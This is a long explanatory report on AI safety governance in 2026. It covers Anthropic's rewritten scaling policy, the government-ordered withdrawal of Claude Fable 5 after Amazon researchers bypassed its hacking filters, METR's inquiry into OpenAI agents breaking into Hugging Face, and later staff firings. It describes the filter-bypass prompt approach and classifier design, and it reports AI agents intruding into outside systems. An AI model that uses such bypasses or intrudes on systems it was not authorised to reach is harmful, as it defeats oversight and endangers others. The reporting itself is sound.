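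For AI that could do the work of a large team of top researchers, Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ from its own plans. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that neither attackers backed by a leading state nor malicious insiders could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. The controls should restrict everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for trouble, and publish the results. These measures are sensible, but Anthropic doesn't have to complete them before it trains the next model.

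In an appendix, Anthropic retained two promises to delay a highly capable model if necessary. The first applies when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second applies when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level is well protected and Anthropic's own protections are worse. Neither promise covers the kind of race that safety researchers fear most, such as one in which four companies are within months of one another and one of them is careless.

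The new policy requires more disclosure. A Risk Report covers all the company's public models and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. In it, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, explain whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk, and describe cases where it departed from its stated practices. If it goes ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy, must approve the report. Under the 2025 text, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, made such decisions and then informed the board and the trust.

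Anthropic must commission an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one and the public version leaves out so much that a safety researcher couldn't judge the conclusion. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is that capable.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, most recently on 8 July, according to its version list (Anthropic, 2026). In version 3.4, the contents page of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) still lists the same main parts.

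### Who wrote it and who approved it

Holden Karnofsky, previously known for co-founding the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, led the rewrite. He is neither a lobbyist nor a machine-learning researcher. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he worked at Anthropic. He joined the company full-time in January 2025, with the policy as his main job, and began pushing for the change a month later. He reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer, so he wasn't part of the government-affairs staff. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. The policy he wrote would disqualify an outside reviewer who had such a tie.

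Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Dario Amodei and the board approved the 2026 rewrite unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarised a TIME report. Karnofsky showed drafts to people privately and answered many of their questions in his post. He wrote that there had been a fair amount of discussion, especially inside the company, about whether the new public goals would motivate staff as much as the old threat of a delay. He didn't describe the trust's advice or say how many of the safety staff agreed with him.

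Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* linked the change to threats the Department of Defense was making against the company at the time. Karnofsky had already been working on the change for a year, so the dispute with the department can't have prompted it, though it could have affected the timing.

The public explanations mostly agree. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with some successes, including better filters against weapons questions and the adoption of similar frameworks by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then explained why it thought the rest of the plan had failed. Karnofsky wrote that some people accepted the change reluctantly, but that he was excited about it and wished it had come sooner.

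### The reasoning behind the change

Anthropic's argument combines findings that its technical staff can check with predictions about companies and governments.

The ambiguity of the tests is a technical matter, and testers are the right people to judge it. In 2023, Anthropic had expected a model to cross a threshold clearly enough to alarm everyone. But by 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so staff could no longer show that the risk was low, and they couldn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were unclear, and stronger models are released before such studies finish. This account fits the mixed results that the Frontier Red Team had published.

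Security engineers can best judge whether one company could build the safeguards that the higher levels would need. Anthropic cited RAND, a research institute, which had written that the top level on its security scale, SL5, was "currently not possible". But Anthropic's own recommendations for the most dangerous models ask for roughly SL4, one level lower, so the example makes the next step look harder than it is. Karnofsky argued more carefully that he saw no plausible way to protect models from states within about two years, except by pausing development, possibly for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the company would slow about as much. If he is right, Anthropic couldn't build the safeguards without slowing down, and in 2023 it had promised to accept the slowdown.

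The case for breaking that promise therefore depends on the claim that a lone pause would do little good. Testers can check part of this claim by estimating how far behind the other companies are, but the rest is a forecast. Anthropic predicts that if it stopped, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its influence and its ability to study the strongest models. Karnofsky added that some companies near the frontier, which he didn't name, would treat a pause as an opportunity. He expected officials to dismiss it as a false alarm. People who study companies and governments can judge these predictions better than people who study models, but even they have few cases to learn from.

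Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Six months later, OpenAI reported its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. The pause was short and partial, but it went further than his prediction suggested.

Anthropic also argues that it always meant its commitments to lead to regulation, which is mostly right. Karnofsky lists three original goals for these policies: pushing companies to improve their safeguards, trying out practices that governments could later require, and building agreement about the risks. He writes that a voluntary pause across the industry was never a core goal. Still, Anthropic didn't make its 2023 promise conditional on any law.

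California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic counts as a success. But none of them had adopted anything like the old policy's specific safeguards or pauses when Anthropic rewrote it. Anthropic concluded that federal action would be slow. Its government-affairs staff probably know as much about that as anyone, but they also work for a company that has less to give up if they predict slow action.

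Karnofsky's own view of how laws get made weakens his case. He observed that legislators find it much easier to require something companies already do than something nobody does. If so, a company that stops promising to pause makes a law requiring pauses a little less likely, and the pessimistic forecast becomes partly self-fulfilling. He replied that companies weren't going to pause anyway, and that regulators were better off knowing this because they might conclude that they can't leave the matter to the companies.

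The last step, from these premises to disclosure and advocacy, includes a value judgement about how much danger it is acceptable for Anthropic to add to the world in exchange for its influence and research. Experts can't settle that question through expertise alone, and the same is true of OpenAI's clause about rivals.

Karnofsky also gave a reason that doesn't depend on political forecasts. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have been forced to stop, at enormous cost, if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He wrote that he had felt great pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. This is rare first-hand testimony about how a commercial consequence can distort a safety judgement. It is a good argument for having someone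 other than the testers' employer make the decision, but Anthropic still makes it and has only removed the automatic consequence.

### Broken promises and the reply to them

Critics have mainly objected that Anthropic broke a promise. Karnofsky wrote that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was committed to pausing on its own, and that the company was responsible for that impression. "Impression" understates this, since Anthropic wrote in 2023 that "we commit to pause". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that nearly every Anthropic employee he had discussed the policy with called it an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. The exception he named was Karnofsky, whose comments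 to him had been consistent.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz devoted the first part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* to trust, asking how far Anthropic had broken promises and how much it had gained from people who relied on them. He also quoted someone who thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its promises. This seems fair, since an employee who joined in 2024 because of the promise can't undo that choice, even if Anthropic had good reasons for the change.

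Karnofsky responded that people should judge a revision on its merits. He worried that if companies can never loosen a safety rule without disgrace, they will write weaker rules from the start. He also noted that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Others feared that the change would encourage rivals to weaken their own policies. He replied that a principled revision sends a better signal than abandoning the promise at the last moment, when keeping it would finally have required a sacrifice. By July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) was describing a wider retreat, though that doesn't show that Anthropic caused it.

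Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that he said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. He was criticizing the race in general rather than this policy, but his criticism challenges the assumption that Anthropic needs to stay at the front for safety's sake. In a television interview that month, Amodei said that Coxon hadn't mainly been talking about Anthropic. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) reports that Coxon rejected this almost immediately.

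So8res is the pen name of Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI. He was unsure whether it can be moral to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely, but he argued that anyone who does so has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. This objection accepts most of Anthropic's premises. If a company can't pause because the government won't act, the quality of its advocacy matters as much as the quality of its safeguards.

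Anthropic's record on advocacy is mixed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that Amodei, unlike the rest of the industry, had called for mandatory government vetting of frontier models before release. In October, however, the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative language but left out some things it wanted. Some ideas in Amodei's essay on slowing the frontier were so new that staff were still working out whether they could become law.

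Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company's opening offer tends to anchor the negotiation, and that this one was too weak. A week later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that the bill was not clearly better than no bill because it would have overridden so much state law. In the February policy, Anthropic had called its recommendations for the industry the "north star" of its policy work. It gave up a binding promise partly in exchange for advocacy, so critics can reasonably expect it to ask for more than it would settle for. A modest draft doesn't prove bad faith, though, since lobbyists rarely ask for everything at once.

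### The statement before the share sale

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its safety reputation to attract investors, staff and the public. They also say it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) describes the signatories as a rare coalition. The statement gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

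*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers cited the February rewrite as evidence that Anthropic had weakened its pledges. Anthropic did weaken them, but not "quietly", since it announced and explained the change on its website and gave TIME an interview about it. The charge about self-improving AI is harder to rebut with the new policy. In the same table, Anthropic lists AI that automates AI research among the most serious dangers and says it can't guarantee the safety of AI that advanced.

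The statement is less useful as a judgment of the policy because its signatories hold such different views. Gretchen Krueger, who co-led OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, signed it, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some signatories work for companies that compete with Anthropic or favour openly released models. The signatories can agree that Anthropic's reputation is misleading without agreeing on whether it should have kept its promise to pause.

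Anthropic had given its main answer to the charge in February, when it said that its safeguards depend partly on what others do and that it now tells the public more about the danger. The strength of that answer depends on the Risk Reports, and Karnofsky admitted that nothing in the policy forces a company to write good ones. He was relying on outsiders to compare them, and METR was already questioning Anthropic's methods by October.

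### Whose judgement prevailed

There is no public evidence that Anthropic's lobbyists pushed this change past its safety staff. The change's main author worked for the officer responsible for the safety policy and had helped invent this kind of policy. The company's chief scientist defended the change. Anthropic filed the announcement under "Policy" on its website, but that doesn't show who was behind the change. The evidence fits much better with safety-minded leaders adopting a policy argument than with policy staff overriding testers.

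The change still made the testers' findings, even the most alarming ones, less likely to stop the company's work. Under the 2023 policy, a test result could require Anthropic to stop a training run unless it had the matching safeguards or changed its rules. Under the 2026 policy, the company's experts still assess the risk and write the report, and separate staff review it, so nobody in a policy department rewrites their findings. But outside the two situations in the appendix, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can read a finding of serious danger, agree with it, and decide that the benefits justify going ahead. Karnofsky may be right that testers will report more candidly now that less depends on their findings.

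## Who briefs governments and outside evaluators about a model's dangers

A Risk Report or a system card contains what a company chooses to publish. Government testers and outside evaluators can learn more by trying a model themselves and questioning the people who built it. Two disputes in 2026 showed who at a company arranges that access and answers those questions. In June the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models after the two sides disagreed about a flaw in one of them. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been the technical contact for an outside investigation.

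### How information about risk leaves a company

Government institutes have been testing frontier models for more than two years. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the British one is the AI Security Institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute, then under a different name, that gave it access to major models before and after release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the British institute, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June 2026.

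Anthropic didn't say in that statement which department manages its testing agreements. The company dealt with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and several national security agencies that spring, so government-affairs staff probably do much of the coordinating, but the facts have to come from engineers. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work beside government evaluators during pre-release tests, and to let those evaluators test its safeguards as well as its models.

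A second channel opened on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, then design a process through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review. Participation is voluntary, and the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. The order does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers this the order's most important clause.

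The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists unknowns including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a participating company can still share models with foreign governments. If companies cannot, the British institute could lose its early access.

Many observers doubt that the framework is voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls it an emerging system of de facto licensing. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now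 dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

In ordinary testing, a company's safety staff understand the results better than any official does. With the classified benchmark, the government holds the questions, and a company tester without a security clearance may be unable to check a surprising score. An executive or lobbyist with a clearance could know more about the government's concern than the engineer who has to address it.

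The third channel is a private agreement with an outside evaluator, in which the company decides what the evaluator may see. METR, a nonprofit that tests models and investigates incidents, worked inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026 under this kind of agreement. A safety researcher handled METR's technical questions, while the company set the scope and could remove confidential material from the report.

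### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong filters against hacking requests, while Mythos had fewer filters and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to prompt Fable that got past the filters and led it to identify several software flaws. Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the problem on 11 June, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

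Another chief executive, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, then responded to the warning. According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, he told officials that the problem was limited and specific, not a full "jailbreak", which would defeat the safeguards altogether. Anthropic also argued that people could easily get the same results from other models. Officials still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, Fortune (2026) reported.

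The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An administration official said the government had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to take down the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to remove both models because of a "national security threat", and offered no further details, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Both accounts could be accurate, since senior people may spend hours on calls and say very little about which prompt caused which output.

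David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or pull the model and that Amodei had refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company never refused to resolve the issue.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It prohibited access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal basis plausible. The department probably relied on export regulations that let it impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, by letter, as it had done with sales of advanced chips to China. It had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

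The order came ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it the compulsory approval system he had ruled out, with even less process.

### Who argued Anthropic's case

Press reports identify most of the people who spoke for the company. Quartz (2026) covered the weekend calls, and WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026) covered the meetings that followed.

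| When | Who spoke for Anthropic | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials |
| 13 June | Tom Brown, co-founder and chief compute officer, and Sarah Heck, head of policy | Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director |
| From 15 June | Brown and Heck, joined by Logan Graham of the Frontier Red Team and Nicholas Carlini, a senior security researcher | Commerce officials, with Lutnick on the telephone from the G7 summit in France |

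Officials also expected to meet Dave Orr. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, identified him as Anthropic's head of safeguards. Graham's team was by then part of the Anthropic Institute, but he still went to Washington when the government had questions about hacking.

Technical staff did meet officials, but only after the order. According to published accounts, cabinet members spoke with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the decisive Friday. Amodei has a scientific background and could follow the argument, but neither he nor Bessent had run the tests. CAISI's researchers knew the safeguards well, and Anthropic said that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. The researchers' knowledge either didn't reach the officials making the decision or didn't persuade them.

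Several reports credit the change of speakers with improving the talks. *Anthropic’s White House Negotiations Are Reportedly On Track* (Pearl, 2026) quotes an anonymous participant who told WIRED that Brown was "not being a weirdo like Dario and can actually engage". According to Fortune (2026), people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Amodei had taken a hands-off role, which reduced friction. But a source in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) denied that Amodei had ever stepped aside. The source said Brown was valuable because his technical knowledge let him go through the model's behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists.

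These anonymous accounts come from people who have a stake in how the story is told. Blaming Amodei's manner makes the order look less arbitrary, and praising Brown's expertise makes Anthropic look cooperative. The talks may also have improved simply because Anthropic started changing its filters.

Heck's part is harder to assess because no one has published what she told the government. As far as the record shows, she and a co-founder led the negotiation, she as policy chief, while specialists explained the model. None of the reports suggests that she altered a technical finding or kept Graham and Carlini away from officials. That arrangement would count as strengthening.

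Anthropic's lack of political allies may have mattered as much as its choice of experts. Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic has bucked the rules of Trump's Washington. It's cost them* that the company, unlike other technology companies, had not hired a "Trump whisperer". Anthropic has since named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, as its first chief global affairs officer.

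### The evidence about the flaw

Neither side disputed that Amazon's technique got past the filters. They disagreed about whether it gave an attacker anything new.

The answer depends partly on how the filters work. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that seem dangerous. It had set Fable's classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a slightly mistaken classifier would still catch the harmful ones. A user who gets past such a filter may therefore get only harmless help, such as finding a routine bug. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous task, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them.

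On 12 June Anthropic classed Amazon's bypass technique as minor. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration with a few minor, already public flaws, and had found that other models could discover them without a bypass.

By 30 June Anthropic had tested more thoroughly and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts called for the order to be reversed. Axios reported that experts had told the administration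 in an open letter that other leading models had the same weakness.

The government has published much less. Sacks said the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and an official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but outsiders cannot compare those results with Anthropic's.

Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence about the software flaws described in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the technique. If the same prompts also worked on a bank's software with a subtle flaw that Fable would find and Haiku would miss, the bypass would be far more useful with Fable, even though both models had done equally well on the easy examples. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed none of the hacking abilities unique to Mythos-class models. An official who heard this by phone on a Friday afternoon could not quickly check it, and might reasonably have wanted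 the model offline for a few days while someone did.

That would justify a short precaution better than it justifies an order with no stated criteria. Even a cautious official should have been able to tell Anthropic which result would satisfy the government.

Anthropic eventually changed its product, training a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to a US official, CAISI and the National Security Agency had rejected the company's earlier changes as inadequate. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, its researchers may have been less alarmed than the officials who ordered the withdrawal, but this account of CAISI's opinion comes from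 Anthropic.

Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. He wrote in a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. The government lifted the remaining controls four days later, and both models were available again on 1 July, though only approved organisations could use Mythos. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026), but he didn't say whether the company had been right about the other models.

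The two sides had also lacked a shared way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting one, which would score a technique on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. It might score high on effort, where a high score means an easy attack, because the prompts seem to have been simple. A policy employee could report the four scores to the Treasury without much distortion, and an official who doubted one would know which test to ask about.

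### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company invited METR to investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days in OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of their investigation.

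OpenAI chose the range of dates the investigators could examine. The investigation didn't cover OpenAI's handling of the incident or its plans for preventing another. The investigators therefore couldn't find out whether safety staff had warned anybody beforehand, or what happened to any such warning. OpenAI didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

OpenAI could also remove anything non-public from the report. It allowed at most 30 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning. The investigators had used over 100 in a private version, so they paraphrased some of the others. In return, they could state at the top of the published report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description of what was missing, and they wrote that it hadn't. This lets readers know whether the conclusions depend on undisclosed information without revealing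 that information.

OpenAI's comments also led METR to edit the report's structure, emphasis and tone. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and its staff worried that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They wrote that these considerations had affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but that they stood by their substantive conclusions.

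The original plan was a two-day visit. After reading the investigators' first report, OpenAI invited them back to clear up questions about how it had assembled the data. In their second report, they pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them again and supplied a more complete set of records. Each round needed someone inside OpenAI who understood both the question and its records. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was the technical point of contact.

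### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. A week later, days after David Robinson had publicly resigned from the safety team, the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* gave a separate explanation for each dismissal.

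Korbak's case involved METR. They wrote that OpenAI had been making up its rules for the investigation as it went along, and that he had tried to follow the rules in place at the time. Elsewhere, Korbak said that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said OpenAI gave its reason only orally, citing the way he had communicated with METR, and never specified what he had said.

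Balesni had been working with other companies on a joint promise to keep models "monitorable". Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and safety staff read it for signs of trouble. A new design might do more of this reasoning in a form that people can't read. To rule out such designs, companies have to tell one another something about what they are building, which is what they most want to keep secret. According to the letter, Balesni coordinated with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

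Wang's case, which did not involve outside groups, began when she received access to an executive's email account for recruiting. The letter says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The three also denied being the source of an article in The Information about a less monitorable OpenAI design, and said the article had harmed their work. They had heard rumours about a leaked board memo, but nobody had asked them about it.

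OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company also said that each of the three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). It released a memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that OpenAI doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

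Outsiders still don't know what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it or which rules they allegedly broke. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. It is also unclear whether colleagues had done similar things without punishment, which would be the best test of the claim that the norms had changed.

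OpenAI's explanation is broad enough to cover all three people but too vague for anyone to check. The researchers' explanation is more detailed, but the charge that OpenAI punished people for working with outsiders fits Korbak and Balesni better than Wang. Wang was a prominent advocate of slowing AI development, which may have made her unpopular, but that is speculation. OpenAI may have legal reasons for not publishing personnel matters, but it could still give the three the details in private, as Balesni invited it to do.

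The letter, OpenAI's published replies and the press accounts by Chan, Forlini, NPR and Nolan mention the head of safety, a research leader, the IT department and a security guard, but no policy or global affairs employees. OpenAI hasn't said who conducted the investigation or whether its lawyers took part. On this evidence, policy staff didn't displace safety staff in this case. A company's executives and security procedures can remove a safety researcher from contact with an evaluator without help from its lobbyists.

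### One authorised channel or direct contact

The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Companies could respond by sending all outside communication through one authorised office, an approach that looks attractive after the events of June. While Anthropic was trying to win back officials who felt it had dismissed their concerns, it published a post dismissing Amazon's report. It also enlisted a security expert whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios. Better coordination might have delayed the post or changed its tone.

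Central control can also make information more accurate. A researcher on a call may guess at a number, and the guess may reach a cabinet secretary's briefing before the team corrects it. Confidentiality is another serious reason for central control. A working jailbreak is useful to criminals, and the records of a break-in may contain the victim's data. An evaluator who receives either by email from a researcher may not have the security to protect it.

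But a single office is slow to answer unexpected questions, and evaluators' most useful questions are often unexpected. METR found that its data were incomplete by working with them. If each query had gone through a policy manager, who passed it to an engineer and then edited the reply, METR would have achieved much less in six days. Officials also gain from direct contact. Someone at CAISI who asks whether a bypass works on harder software needs to hear from a person who has tried it, or to be told that nobody has yet.

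The office would also gain a good deal of power over which bad news gets reported. If its head reports to an executive who is negotiating a launch, the office could leave a tester's doubts out of a briefing without anyone lying, and the official being briefed would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

Companies can coordinate briefings without relying on a single spokesperson. Policy staff could arrange the meetings, keep a record of what the company has promised, and make sure that different agencies get the same facts. Named technical staff could then answer questions directly, under written rules about what they must hold back. Lawyers or security staff could remove secrets, and the evaluator could say whether the removals affected its conclusions, as METR did. Anthropic's plan to place engineers beside government testers would do part of this. OpenAI's September promise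 to give outside evaluators continuing access would also help. The three people OpenAI dismissed had feared that it would back away from that promise, but the company said after dismissing them that it was still committed to bringing evaluators in, NPR reported.

Even under good rules, the technical contact is in a weak position because they work for the company being evaluated. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on X that California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government or complain internally, but not those who give information to private groups. He thought it probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private groups. There is a good reason for this limit, since anyone can call themselves a safety organisation. But OpenAI had invited METR in. A narrower protection could cover employees whom a company has assigned to answer an evaluator's questions, as long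 as their answers stay within written limits. The company could still dismiss someone who leaks its designs.

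## Company letters and staff letters on California's AI safety bills

Employees who disagree with their company's position on AI risk can also write publicly to lawmakers. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, but 37 people who worked for them signed a statement supporting it. Readers can compare what the companies and some of their staff told the same officials, and see which arguments SB 53, the milder bill that became law a year later, reflected.

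### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, aimed SB 1047 at developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Each developer would have needed a safety and security protocol, much like the frontier safety frameworks that several companies had already adopted voluntarily. The final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have let the attorney general see the unredacted protocol. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and take reasonable care to prevent that. It would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and file yearly statements of compliance, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, also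 lists annual audits, a regulatory board and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The bill would have protected employees who reported dangers.

### OpenAI's letter and the reply from two former employees

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on 21 August 2024 to oppose the bill (OpenAI, 2024). He supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but spent nearly all of the letter on who should regulate them. He argued that biological, chemical and nuclear dangers are national security matters that belong with federal agencies that have the expertise, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists. He also warned that state regulation would slow innovation, weaken America's lead over countries such as China, and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

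The point about expertise is the best of these. Anthropic, for example, had relied on a federal agency to test what Claude knew about nuclear weapons. That is a good reason for federal testing, but not for stopping a state from making a company publish and follow its safety plan.

Kwon supported the prediction that people would leave by quoting Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In a letter to Wiener, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, she had warned of "a real risk that companies will decide to incorporate in other jurisdictions" or withhold models from California. She is an odd source for Kwon to use, because she was forecasting what companies like OpenAI would do. Kwon could have said what OpenAI itself would do, but he didn't say that it would leave.

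Wiener responded that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is slightly unfair, since Kwon did object to giving state bodies enforcement powers, but he named no test, safeguard or deadline that OpenAI would have trouble meeting. Similarly, Meta wrote that the bill would deter innovation, and more than 130 startup founders and the incubator Y Combinator complained that its vague language could "kill California tech", according to The Markup (2024).

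Two former employees, William Saunders from the technical staff and Daniel Kokotajlo from the policy staff, answered OpenAI's letter two days after Kwon sent it. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by the company's position.

In their reply, the two former employees wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures, had suffered a major security breach despite claiming strict controls, and had dismissed a colleague partly for raising security concerns. They also said that OpenAI had threatened departing staff with the loss of vested shares worth millions of dollars unless they gave up the right to criticise it. Former employees can speak about such events with more authority than a legislator, although these two gave few details.

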